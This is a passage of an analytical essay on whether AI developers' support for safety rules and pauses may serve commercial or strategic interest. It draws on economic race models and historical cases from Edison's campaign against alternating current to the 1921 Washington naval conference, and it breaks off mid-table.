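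Suppose every customer buys the best model, so the leader earns all the revenue and the follower earns none. The market is worth 10 a year now and will be worth 15 once both firms have developed their next model. The leader has a 60% chance of staying ahead, so if development continues, it can expect 60% of 15, or 9, and the follower can expect 6. Under a freeze, the leader is certain to earn 10 and the follower gets nothing. The freeze therefore leaves the leader 1 better off and the follower 6 worse off.

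The leader prefers a freeze when its chance of staying ahead, multiplied by the factor by which the market grows, is less than one. Here the market grows by half, so the leader prefers a freeze if its chance is below two thirds. A leader that feels secure would rather continue, while one that expects to lose its lead has a purely commercial reason to argue that everyone should stop. That leader should still oppose a cap that lets its rival catch up.

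Today's AI market only partly fits this story. The lead has changed often, which should make any leader nervous. But open-weight models that are months behind the frontier have plenty of paying users, so the best model doesn't capture the whole market.

### Three developers and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate how much of the hurry comes from competition. The race runs from a model that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three identical developers decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out all three. If they survive, one of them wins a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a developer's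 odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

| Case | Share spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the share | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule maximises the developers' joint payoff. At 0.06%, it nearly halts capability research, though models still improve because computing power keeps doubling every six months.

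To explain the difference, Gan asks how much one more month of delay must lower the total hazard before a developer accepts it. Under a common rule, the month only has to make up for receiving the reward later, which costs 0.25%. A racing developer demands much more, for two reasons. It bears only a third of the loss that its own haste causes, and it would lose ground in the contest for the prize. With N developers, a monthly discount rate r, a contest of strength κ and a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's final value, the developer accepts the month only if it lowers the hazard by at least

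Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

In Gan's main case, that is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times what the common rule requires.

The share of the danger that the prize for speed accounts for depends on whether it is removed first or second. Removing it first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each developer instead starts by counting all of the hazard its own research adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the prize then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A developer that counts a third of the hazard gives every gain from speed, including the prize, three times as much weight as one that counts all of it. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the prize accounts for 69% or 20% of the gap, depending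 on the order, and 44% on average.

All three developers gain from the common rule. By Gan's formulas, their expected payoffs more than triple when the risk at full speed is 75%, and rise by roughly a fifth when it is 25%. A developer could therefore lobby hard for a binding slowdown purely out of self-interest, without wanting to hurt anyone.

A developer that slows down alone fares badly. If one of the three adopts the share that the common rule would set, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as a common rule would bring. The restrained developer arrives about four years after its rivals, so its chance of the prize drops from a third to about 1%. A developer can therefore sincerely want a law that slows everyone and still refuse to slow down first.

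The rule would be legally awkward, because it amounts to competitors agreeing to delay better products. Gan would treat safety and pacing standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that exempting those standards from competition law would be harmless.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These figures are judgements rather than measurements. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. A large role for the contest is therefore partly built into the assumptions.

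The fit fails if the race at full speed would take less than about 13 months, or if its chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8%. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of 5% to 10%, though those surveys weren't about a race at full speed. When the chance is that low, discounting and the shared hazard are enough to make developers race at least as hard as Gan assumed. They still race faster than is good for them as a group, but the prize isn't needed to explain why.

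The model also leaves out developers' revenue from customers during the race and doesn't let them change strategy when a rival pulls ahead. Its most important limitation is that it treats the developers as identical, which rules out the possibility, seen in the leader-follower example, that a common rule favours one of them.

### An accord that leaves speed alone

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to set up internal safety controls and a team to check that the controls work, to use an outside auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

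Gan finds that the accord would not slow the race. Each developer would still gain as much from arriving early, so it would still devote half its computing power to capability research. The accord could reduce the danger by increasing safety work, but developers would offset part of the gain. If every developer had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, racing developers would put all the rest into capability research, and the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%. These figures concern the amount of safety work, and the model can't be used to judge how well the audits would function.

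If the accord slows nobody, it can't slow a rival. But the fixed cost of an audit, which Gan's model leaves out, might still burden a smaller company.

### Fewer competitors or more openness

Race models also provide a safety argument for having fewer competitors. In Gan's main case, two developers would each devote 11% of their computing power to capability research, and the risk of catastrophe would be 53%. With four or five developers, the share would be 95%, the most the model allows, and the risk would be 81%. Gan assumes here that adding developers doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given research share. If each new developer instead adds its own hazard, each may slow down as the number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

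Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached a similar conclusion about firms that divide resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of it to speed and raises the risk of disaster. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can sometimes improve welfare, but so can regulating resources, giving firms ways to commit themselves, or having a cautious public developer enter the race.

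An incumbent could quote this research to keep out new competitors, such as a public developer. The research would support the incumbent's claim that fewer racers are safer, but not the assumption that the incumbent should be one of those that remain.

Gan's result on openness is even less welcome to a closed developer. If every developer immediately publishes its findings about capability, no one can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each developer's research also advances them all together, so each one weighs the full hazard against its own gain from arriving sooner. In this ideal case, the developers slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

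Publishing a model's weights falls well short of that. The developer has usually had the model for some time and may keep its methods secret, so some of the competition remains. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out, can also use whatever is published. The result therefore doesn't show that today's open-weight models slow the race, but it does undermine the assumption that restricting openness must make a race safer.

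### Sanctions that slow a rival too much

Researchers have also built models to study when it is worth slowing down a careless developer at all. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled a race in which developers either take precautions in every round or ignore them. A careless developer moves s times as fast as a careful one, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more.

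When the race is short and the final prize outweighs the income along the way, careful development is better for the group if p is above 1 − 1/s. But against a careful rival, a careless developer gets the whole prize, while a careful one gets half. Against a careless rival, a careless developer gets half and a careful one gets nothing. Added across both kinds of rival, the careless developer gets three times as much, and it also finishes faster. Carelessness therefore spreads unless p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

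If careless developers are one and a half times as fast as careful ones, the two limits are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers take precautions anyway, so rules add nothing. Between the limits, rules help because developers would otherwise choose a course that leaves them all worse off. Below 33%, developers as a group do better by moving fast, so rules that impose caution make them worse off.

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues then let careful developers punish careless ones. The punisher gives up some of its own speed to reduce its rival's, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to share knowledge. Between the two limits, this can reduce carelessness even if the punisher loses as much speed as its target. Below the lower limit, a sanction that slows the target a lot and the punisher only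 a little does harm.

Suppose the careful developer's speed is 1 and the careless one's is 1.5. A sanction that slows the careful developer by 0.1 and the careless one by 0.7 leaves them at 0.9 and 0.8. The careful developer now wins the race, and others copy it, even though the risk is too low to justify the caution. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. It matches Sacks's accusation against Anthropic fairly closely, although the punishers in the model act only against real carelessness. Han and colleagues mention in passing that someone might slow a competitor for nefarious reasons, such as to gain a speed advantage, but they don't model this.

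Rewards for careful developers don't cause this problem, so Han and colleagues favour them while the level of risk is unclear, and favour sanctions once it is known to be high. Honest and cynical developers would both prefer sanctions on their rivals. A developer's willingness to accept rewards for careful rivals instead may therefore be evidence about its motives.

### States that might choose to pause

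No common authority can make states pause, so each must find a pause worthwhile for itself. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states that each either race towards superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all economically relevant tasks) or pause to make it as safe as possible. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both. A pausing state is safe if it wins, but pausing makes it less likely to beat a racing rival.

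The decision turns on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win safely. Take one of the paper's cases, in which the winner gets everything and the states are fairly certain what it takes to succeed. If the front-runner would win 90% of the time when both make the same choice, the formulas give these results:

- If a catastrophe is less than 0.97 times as bad as winning is good, both states race.
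- If it is between 0.97 and 3.66 times as bad, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races.
- If it is more than 3.66 times as bad, both pause.

When neither state is ahead, a joint pause can last only if a catastrophe would be at least about 1.6 times as bad for both, and even then each will race if it expects the other to. The model supports the common objection that a state may keep racing while its rival pauses, but not the claim that racing is always in a state's interest.

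In this model, a front-runner accepts a pause more readily because the pause removes the danger without ending the contest, and the front-runner keeps its 90% chance of winning. In the leader-follower example, by contrast, a freeze stops the leader's profits from growing, and a cap lets the follower catch up. Leaders' support for a pause therefore depends heavily on whether they would keep their lead through it.

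Roussel and colleagues argue that concern about losing control of AI has been rising among experts, governments and the public, which could bring a joint pause closer. Their evidence is mostly open letters, polls and new institutions from 2023 and 2024, which show little about what either government would give up. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The model has only two countries, which choose once and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be.

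That last assumption removes the reason for suspicion. Suppose the front-runner privately thinks a catastrophe would be only half as bad as winning is good. Both states would then race, and the front-runner's expected payoff would be 0.69, where a safe win counts as 1. If it could persuade the laggard that a catastrophe would be four times as bad, the laggard would pause. The front-runner would then do best to pause too, and its payoff would rise to 0.90. It therefore has a motive to exaggerate, and the laggard has a reason to discount the warning, even if it is true. Economists call such a warning cheap talk, because a false one is as easy to give as a true one.

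## Historical cases: firms that argued from safety

Governments usually have to guess a company's motive for warning them about a hazard, but historians can sometimes find evidence of it in the company's letters. For each past campaign, they can ask whether the hazard was real, who would have paid for the proposed rule, what the company's documents show about its motive, and what happened to the rival and to safety.

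### Edison and alternating current

In 1882 Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York that supplied direct current (DC), which flows one way, at 110 volts. At that voltage, a station could serve customers only within about a mile, because longer lines needed too much copper. In 1886 George Westinghouse began selling alternating current (AC) systems, in which the current reverses direction many times a second. A transformer can raise the voltage of AC for transmission and lower it near the customer, so one station could supply a much larger area. By the end of 1887 Westinghouse had 68 AC stations to Edison's 121 DC stations, and Edison's salesmen were losing bids to cheaper AC systems.

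The hazard was real. Lighting companies had strung badly insulated wires over New York's streets, some carrying thousands of volts. High-voltage lines killed at least five people in the city in the last four months of 1889, according to the Thomas A. Edison Papers, a project at Rutgers University. One victim, a telegraph lineman named John Feeks, died in a tangle of wires in front of a crowd of thousands.

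It is harder to say how much of the danger came from AC itself. According to Hughes's *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current* (1958), Harold Brown, an electrical engineer who led the public campaign against AC, blamed it for thirty deaths, while Westinghouse's investigators found only one that it might have caused. Both counts came from interested parties. Better evidence comes from Elihu Thomson, an inventor whose company, Thomson-Houston, also wanted to sell AC. He advised against it on safety grounds until he found a protective device for the transformer. The company then began selling AC equipment in 1887.

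Brown began his campaign in June 1888 with a letter to the *New York Evening Post*. He then asked the city's Board of Electrical Control to limit AC to 300 volts. He had no known connection to Edison at that point, but Edison soon lent him a laboratory and an assistant, Arthur Kennelly. On 30 July, in a lecture room at Columbia College, Brown shocked a caged dog with up to 1,000 volts of DC, which it survived, then killed it with 330 volts of AC. Critics objected that the earlier shocks had weakened the dog, so four days later he killed three more with AC alone.

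In December Brown killed four calves and a horse at Edison's laboratory with 750 volts of AC. New York had just adopted electrocution for capital punishment, and a society of doctors and lawyers that was working out the method watched the experiment and recommended AC. But Brown hadn't tested DC on the large animals, so the experiment didn't show that DC was safer.

The proposed 300-volt limit would not have affected Edison, whose New York lines never carried more than 220 volts, but AC systems sent out current at 1,000 volts or more. For the same power and losses, the copper a line needs is inversely proportional to the square of its voltage. A line designed for 1,000 volts would therefore have needed about eleven times as much copper at 300 volts, which would have removed most of AC's advantage.

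Letters connect this campaign to Edison's company. In January 1889 its treasurer, Frank Hastings, told Edison that Brown's circular on the danger of AC had gone to mayors, council members, insurers and leading businessmen in every American town of more than 5,000 people. Some mayors had invited Brown to inspect their electrical plants, and Hastings asked in the same letter to borrow an instrument for him. The next month, Hastings sent Brown a list of Missouri officials who should each receive a pamphlet.

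The city of Scranton, Pennsylvania, also hired Brown as an expert to check its street lamps and make its overhead wires safer. When he learned that a local company was about to install AC, he laid "great stress" on an ordinance prohibiting AC above 800 volts. On 17 March 1889 he wrote to Edison asking for a few lines to show the mayor, if Edison could "conscientiously" send them, so that he could add Scranton to the cities that had shut out high-voltage AC. Edison replied five days later with a signed testimonial. That July, testifying in a lawsuit over the electric chair, Edison denied being closely involved with Brown.

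The company used the same warning to sell its equipment. In March 1889, while it was competing to light the US Senate, Uriah Painter wrote to Edward Johnson, the company's president, asking him to send the committee's chairman a copy of an earlier letter about the danger of AC.

The *New York Sun* exposed the arrangement in August 1889 by printing 45 letters to and from Brown. The letters described how Edison's company and Thomson-Houston had helped him obtain Westinghouse generators for New York's executions, which the *Sun* called a conspiracy against Westinghouse. Hughes considers the letters authentic, partly because Brown offered a $500 reward for the conviction of whoever had stolen papers from his desk. The state used a Westinghouse generator in August 1890 for the first execution by electric chair.

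There is also good evidence that Edison believed what he said. In November 1886, long before the public campaign, he wrote privately to Johnson: "Just as certain as death Westinghouse will kill a customer within six months". Three years later, in *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, he wrote that his company had bought patents for a complete AC system and that its minute-book recorded his protest. Refusing to sell a product one is free to sell is a costly signal, because it gives up profit that an insincere person usually would not. But Edison also thought AC was unreliable and a poor investment, so he may not have expected to lose much by refusing it.

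In the same article, Edison argued from a real hazard to a rule that would have ruined his competitors. He proposed limiting DC to 600 or 700 volts, which would also have hurt companies that ran street lamps on high-voltage DC. He found it hard to name any safe limit for AC and said he would personally like to prohibit it. He rejected the popular remedy of burying the wires because he thought their insulation would fail underground. In his view, the only purpose of high voltage was to save money on copper and land. Cities were buying AC because of that saving, which brought electric light to places where Edison's system was too expensive.

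Westinghouse answered with his own safety rule. According to Hughes, he recommended allowing into homes only current that a transformer had separated from the main lines, which he argued would reduce the risk of fire. Transformers don't work with steady direct current, so the rule would have shut out Edison's system. Each man had found a real weakness in the other's technology and proposed a rule that his own equipment already met.

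Edison's campaign against high-voltage alternating current (AC) failed. New York decided to put its wires underground, which he had argued against, and began cutting down overhead wires after a court allowed it in December 1889. In February 1890 Edison took part in hearings on a Virginia bill against high-voltage current. The bill failed after opponents pointed out that only two of the state's fourteen electrified towns used his system. In 1892 his company merged with Thomson-Houston to form General Electric, which sold AC equipment. Engineers made high voltage acceptable with better insulation, buried cables and safer transformers, and by 1917 more than 95% of the electricity generated in the United States was AC.

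Edison's company intended to bend policy and acted on that intent, but it produced no lasting shift, so this was attempted capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. The people who made the attempt probably believed much of their own warning.

### AT&T and other companies' equipment

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, had more success because it wrote the rule itself. Its tariff, the list of prices and conditions it filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), barred customers from attaching any device that the telephone company had not supplied. AT&T argued that it was responsible for the whole network and couldn't maintain good service if others connected equipment to it. The rule hurt makers of other devices and customers who wanted them, while it protected the market of AT&T's own manufacturing arm, Western Electric.

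The Hush-A-Phone was a cup with no electrical parts that fitted over the mouthpiece of a telephone so that people nearby couldn't overhear the call. Its maker complained to the FCC in 1948, and in 1955 the commission sided with AT&T because the cup made the speaker's voice harder to hear at the other end. A federal appeals court overturned the decision in *Hush-A-Phone v. United States* (1956). The judges noted that a caller could get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and held that customers may use their telephones in ways that benefit them privately without harming the public.

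AT&T then allowed devices like the Hush-A-Phone but kept most of its ban. Thomas Carter, a Texan, was the next to challenge it. He sold a cradle that linked a telephone to a two-way radio, so that someone on an oil field, for example, could talk to a caller on the ordinary network. The user put the handset into the cradle, which relayed the sound without an electrical connection to the line. Carter sold about 3,500 of these Carterfones between 1959 and 1966. AT&T warned customers that using one broke the tariff, and Carter sued.

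In its 1968 *Carterfone* decision, the FCC found that the Carterfone did not harm the telephone network and that AT&T's tariff had been unlawful from the start because it banned harmless and harmful devices alike. Telephone companies could still propose reasonable standards to prevent real harm. The clearest fault in AT&T's position was that the tariff provided no way to tell safe equipment from dangerous equipment, which a company worried about danger would have wanted.

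Some equipment could in fact do harm. In 1970 a National Academy of Sciences panel reported that connecting equipment to the telephone network without controls could expose repair workers to dangerous voltages and disturb other people's calls. The panel accepted either of two remedies, a protective device between the customer's equipment and the line, or technical standards with a programme to certify equipment that met them. AT&T had already chosen the first, and required customers to rent the device from the telephone company. The rental made competitors' equipment more expensive to use, even when it was as safe as AT&T's own.

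Litton, a competitor that sold office telephone systems, sued and persuaded a jury that AT&T had used the device requirement to protect its monopoly. A federal appeals court upheld damages of about $277 million in *Litton v. AT&T* (1983). By then the FCC had adopted the second remedy, a programme approved in 1975 that let any manufacturer register equipment that met the standards and let customers plug it straight in. Answering machines, fax machines and modems spread without the breakdown that AT&T had predicted. So the hazard was real, but a much narrower rule was enough to control it.

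### Philip Morris and tobacco regulation

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, had supported such a law since about 2000. Its main competitors, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed it, and critics nicknamed it the Marlboro Monopoly Act after Philip Morris's best-selling brand.

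Smoking was killing roughly 400,000 Americans a year, so the hazard was beyond serious dispute, but there was disagreement over whom the law would burden. The law restricted advertising, which a small brand needs more than a well-known one does. It also required companies to get the FDA's permission to introduce new products or to claim that a product was less harmful than cigarettes, while products already on sale in February 2007 could stay on the market without review. Reynolds and Lorillard argued that these rules would preserve Marlboro's lead and keep safer alternatives from smokers.

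Other parts of the law fit this explanation less well. The law funded the FDA's tobacco work through fees proportional to market share, so Philip Morris would pay about half of the fees on cigarettes. It banned fruit and sweet flavours but exempted menthol, which mattered most to Lorillard, the maker of the leading menthol brand. It also barred the FDA from banning all cigarettes or reducing their nicotine to zero, which protected every cigarette company.

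Lawsuits forced the tobacco industry to release millions of internal documents, so researchers can examine Philip Morris's reasons for seeking regulation in unusual detail. McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, found that the company was trying to repair a public image that was hurting its share price, political influence and employees' morale. It hoped regulation would make it look like a responsible seller of a risky product and improve its position in court. These motives were selfish, but different from the one Reynolds and Lorillard alleged.

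The effect on competition is also unclear. Marlboro still had about two fifths of the cigarette market a decade later, much as before, and Reynolds bought Lorillard in 2015. The most disruptive newcomer, the e-cigarette company Juul, grew quickly anyway, partly because the FDA did not extend its authority to e-cigarettes until 2016. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 21% in 2009 to under 12% in 2021. The rate had been falling for decades, and a large rise in the federal cigarette tax also took effect in 2009, so the decline can't all be attributed to the law.

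### Meat and toys

In the American meat trade, both large and small firms have been accused of using safety arguments against rivals. During the 1880s, a few large Chicago packers began shipping beef across the country in refrigerated railway cars and undercut local slaughterers who worked with live cattle. Libecap (1992), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection and Antitrust*, describes how the local firms responded by claiming that Chicago beef came from diseased animals. Some states passed laws reflecting this claim. Minnesota required inspectors to examine cattle within the state shortly before slaughter, which excluded beef from Chicago. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *Minnesota v. Barber* (1890).

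Here the smaller, established firms used the safety argument against large, more efficient entrants, the Chicago meatpackers. Cattle disease was real, but Libecap finds little support for the claim that dressed beef from Chicago was especially unsafe. The packers came to want federal inspection because a government stamp could counter the rumours and reopen European markets that had banned American pork. Congress passed an inspection law in 1891, and the packers kept growing.

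The Meat Inspection Act of 1906 followed Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* and a government report that confirmed filthy conditions in Chicago's plants. In *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the big packers welcomed the law because it burdened their small competitors and improved their reputation abroad. His critics point out that the packers fought the original bill hard. They got Congress to make taxpayers fund the inspections and to drop a requirement to date canned meat. The law also exempted meat sold within a single state, which spared many of the small firms it supposedly targeted. The packers' conduct looks more like an attempt to reduce the cost of a law they couldn't avoid than a plan to use it against rivals.

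A similar argument followed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which Congress passed after a series of recalls. Mattel, the largest American toy company, had imported as many as two million toys with too much lead in their paint. Lead can damage children's brains, and in 2006 a four-year-old had died after swallowing a metal charm made almost entirely of lead. The law required independent laboratories to test children's products. Such a test has a fixed cost, which can exceed what a craftsman earns from making fifty wooden trains.

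The law let companies use their own laboratories if they shielded the staff from commercial pressure, and in 2009 regulators approved several Mattel laboratories. Small toymakers were understandably angry that a company whose toys had helped prompt the law could test its own products while they had to pay outside laboratories. But this doesn't show that Mattel sought the testing rule to hurt them. Congress relaxed the requirements for small producers in 2011, which suggests that the original burden was at least partly a drafting mistake.

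### DuPont and the ozone layer

A rule that serves a company's commercial interest can also be sound. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, opposed most restrictions for the next decade. It endorsed international limits in 1986, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century.

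In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), Maxwell and Briscoe attribute DuPont's shift to supporting limits on CFCs to the profits it could expect from substitutes. CFCs were cheap and many companies could make them, while substitutes would be more expensive and would favour companies with large research budgets. Nobody would buy the substitutes unless governments restricted CFCs. A cap on production also raises the price of the CFCs that companies may still sell, and in 1989 Congress imposed a tax on CFCs that captured some of this gain.

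Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) disputes that explanation. DuPont had largely stopped its work on substitutes in the early 1980s and had no secret product ready in 1986. Parson gives more weight to new scientific assessments and to the company's fear that the United States would restrict CFCs unilaterally, leaving foreign competitors unrestricted. DuPont's behaviour in March 1988 partly supports his account. Early that month its chairman told senators that the science didn't justify a rapid end to CFCs. A NASA-led panel then reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and within ten days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

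Both accounts can be partly right. The evidence may have convinced DuPont that CFCs had to be phased out, while the prospect of selling substitutes made that conclusion easier to accept. DuPont's motive made little difference to the ozone layer, which is slowly recovering now that rich countries have stopped nearly all CFC production, as they had by 1996. Rejecting the limits because DuPont stood to profit from them would have been a serious mistake.

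### A law that drug companies fought

Established companies often oppose safety rules that later protect them. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on drug prices, and he pushed for a law that would, among other things, make companies prove that a drug worked before selling it. The industry's trade association fought the bill, and by June 1962 the association's allies in the Senate had removed much of it.

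A month later Americans learned about thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had kept it off the American market under the existing law by repeatedly asking for better evidence of its safety. The scandal revived Kefauver's bill, and Congress passed it unanimously that October. The final law left out his proposal to make drug companies license their patents to competitors, which was one important win for the companies.

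Existing companies paid much of the cost at first, because the law also applied to drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938, and the resulting review found more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective. Yet large companies eventually benefited because, as Peltzman noted, they could afford the trials more easily than small ones. These companies had tried to stop the law in 1962, but an observer who inferred motives from who benefited, as Stigler recommended, might conclude that they had asked for it.

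### Why famous cases give no base rate

People remember these cases largely because someone exposed a motive, so the proportion of insincere companies among them is not a reliable estimate for AI developers. The *Sun* obtained stolen letters, Litton could demand AT&T's files in court, and lawsuits opened the tobacco industry's archives. A company that honestly supported a sensible rule and got it without a fight gave nobody a reason to search its files.

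Famous cases can badly mislead researchers about how often companies campaign for safety rules mainly to hurt a rival. Suppose that is the main aim of ten out of 100 campaigns. If five of those ten become famous, but only two of the other 90 do, then 71% of the famous campaigns were meant mainly to hurt a rival, although the true share is 10%. The records can also understate the share, since a company that hid its motive well would appear sincere. To estimate the true share, researchers would need to examine every company on a full list of those that asked for safety rules in some period, chosen before anyone knew their motives.

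## Historical cases: states that proposed limits on arms

A company can ask a government to restrain its rivals, but a state that wants to slow another state usually needs that state's consent. The rival can refuse, and it will ask what the proposer stands to gain. Governments had to answer that question about five well-known proposals between 1898 and 1968.

### Russia's call for a freeze

On 24 August 1898 the Russian foreign minister, Count Muraviev, told the ambassadors in St Petersburg that Tsar Nicholas II wanted an international conference to stop the growth of armaments. Hawkins (1986), in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899*, points out that Russia was asking for a freeze that would preserve existing forces and the balance of power, rather than for disarmament.

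Russia was struggling to keep up. It was trying to modernise its industry and railways, and the cost of weapons was a heavier burden on it than on Germany and Austria-Hungary, its main potential enemies. Best adds in *Peace conferences and the century of total war* that Russia specifically wanted to avoid having to match the new artillery Austria was introducing into its army.

The most detailed account of that motive comes from *The Eclipse of Russia* (Dillon, 1918), by a journalist who was a friend of Sergei Witte, the Russian finance minister. According to Dillon, the war minister, General Kuropatkin, wrote that Germany and France already had improved guns and that Russia and Austria would have to follow. Russia and Austria were not rich, and if both bought the guns, neither would gain on the other, so he suggested that neither buy them.

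Witte thought Austria would never believe such an offer. It would conclude that Russia was either saving money for an attack or nearly bankrupt, in which case Austria should buy the guns and force Russia to spend more. He suggested making the same proposal to every nation, so that Austria would have less reason for suspicion. He later told Dillon that he had been looking for "some ruse" to make Austria discuss disarmament instead of buying guns.

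Dillon concluded that the aim was to deceive Austria and let Russia gain an advantage over its enemies, but his own story supports a milder charge. Under Kuropatkin's plan neither country would have had the new guns, so Russia would have saved money without gaining strength. The story also comes from Witte, who despised Muraviev and appears in it as the cleverest person involved. The Wairarapa Age's *New Light on the Peace Conference* (1907) tells much the same story, but its source was a newspaper correspondent, apparently Dillon himself, so it isn't independent confirmation. Dillon also says, unlike Best, that Austria had not yet improved its guns. If Best is right, a freeze would have interrupted Austria's purchase and left Russia better off than Kuropatkin's even-handed reasoning implies.

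Best thinks the tsar's motives were mixed. Nicholas had seen a book by Ivan Bloch, a railway magnate, which argued that new technology had made war pointless and unthinkable. Peace campaigners took the tsar at his word, and more than a million people signed a women's petition supporting him. Like Yandle's Baptists, they gave the proposal moral support, whatever the ministers' motives were.

Other governments were more suspicious. According to Hucker's *British Peace Activism and 'New' Diplomacy* (2015), Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany dismissed the proposal as an attempt to relieve the strain on Russia's finances. The British War Office wanted to be sure the proposal wasn't a ruse to shrink the British navy until a coalition of other powers could challenge it. In January 1899 *The Spectator* said that Austria would benefit more than anyone from a freeze, yet Austrian newspapers called the idea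 impractical. One reasoned that Russia must be expecting a war soon.

The conference met at The Hague that May. The Russians argued that military budgets wasted money that could pay for social welfare, and the German delegates replied that their country could afford both. A Dutch delegate, presenting a Russian proposal to ban new kinds of small arms, said it would be an insult to states to suppose they could break their word. The senior German delegate agreed, and that ended the discussion of inspection. The conference agreed on laws of war and a court of arbitration, but on armaments it produced only a resolution calling limits on military budgets "extremely desirable".

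The 1899 Hague conference banned bullets that expand or flatten in the body. The British army used them in India, and its delegates argued that the wounds were no worse than those from the muskets that European armies had recently used. Only the Americans supported them. Best thinks that a general wish to embarrass the British contributed to the result. The ban was also easier for other states to accept because it mainly restricted Britain.

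### Churchill's naval holiday

Britain was ahead when it proposed a freeze, whereas Russia had proposed one because it was struggling to keep up. In March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, suggested that Britain and Germany take a year's "holiday" from building battleships. Britain would skip five ships if Germany skipped the three it was expected to start. In October 1913 he offered to delay four British ships for a year if Germany delayed two.

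Britain would have given up more ships than Germany, but it would also have saved more money and kept its lead, which Churchill wanted to hold at about 16 ships to 10. Germany would have had to stop trying to catch up for a year. The proposal resembles the common freeze in the leader-follower example, except that battleships earned no profit, so stopping cost the leader much less.

German newspapers saw the offer as a sign of weakness. The Auckland Star's *Holiday Proposal* (1913) reported that, according to some of them, Churchill wanted to give shipyards time to clear a backlog of work, while German yards, which were short of orders, would have to close. The conservative *Kreuz-Zeitung* thought that he had made the offer because Britain couldn't keep pace with Germany's normal rate of building. Witte had predicted that Austria would react to a Russian offer in much the same way.

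Officials were more polite. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told parliament in April 1913 that experts saw obstacles, but that it was a great step forward that such a proposal could be made at all. Germany would wait for concrete terms, according to *Britain and Germany*, a cable printed in a New Zealand newspaper. He was introducing a bill to enlarge the army at the time. The German ambassador in London thought Churchill was entirely serious, but Germany's rulers opposed the plan (International Churchill Society, 2015).

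Many people in Britain did too. The Conservative opposition called it unworkable, and the officials who made foreign policy didn't want to negotiate with Germany about arms. *The "Naval Holiday"* reported from London that the British press was also unenthusiastic by October 1913. Britain and Germany reached no agreement, and they were at war by August 1914.

Germany had little reason to accept a permanent second place while it believed it could afford to compete. The difficulty of checking compliance can't explain the failure, because a battleship took two years or more to build, in a shipyard that foreign naval officers could watch.

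### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States was the country best placed to win a naval race, and it could have won if its taxpayers had been willing to pay for it. According to a U.S. Navy history, a building plan that President Woodrow Wilson proposed in 1919 would have added more than 50 major ships and made the American fleet surpass the British. But voters had turned against Wilson's agenda, and his successor, Warren Harding, saw that he could gain politically by supporting arms limitation.

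Charles Evans Hughes, Harding's secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington on 12 November 1921. The delegates expected pleasantries, but he read out the names of ships that each country, including the United States, should scrap or stop building, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. He also proposed that nobody start another battleship or battlecruiser for ten years, and that the American, British and Japanese fleets stay at a ratio of 10:10:6. The table gives the tonnage in his opening offer, counting unfinished ships at their planned size.

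| Country | Tons to give up | Tons to keep | Share given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 845,740 | 500,650 | 63% |
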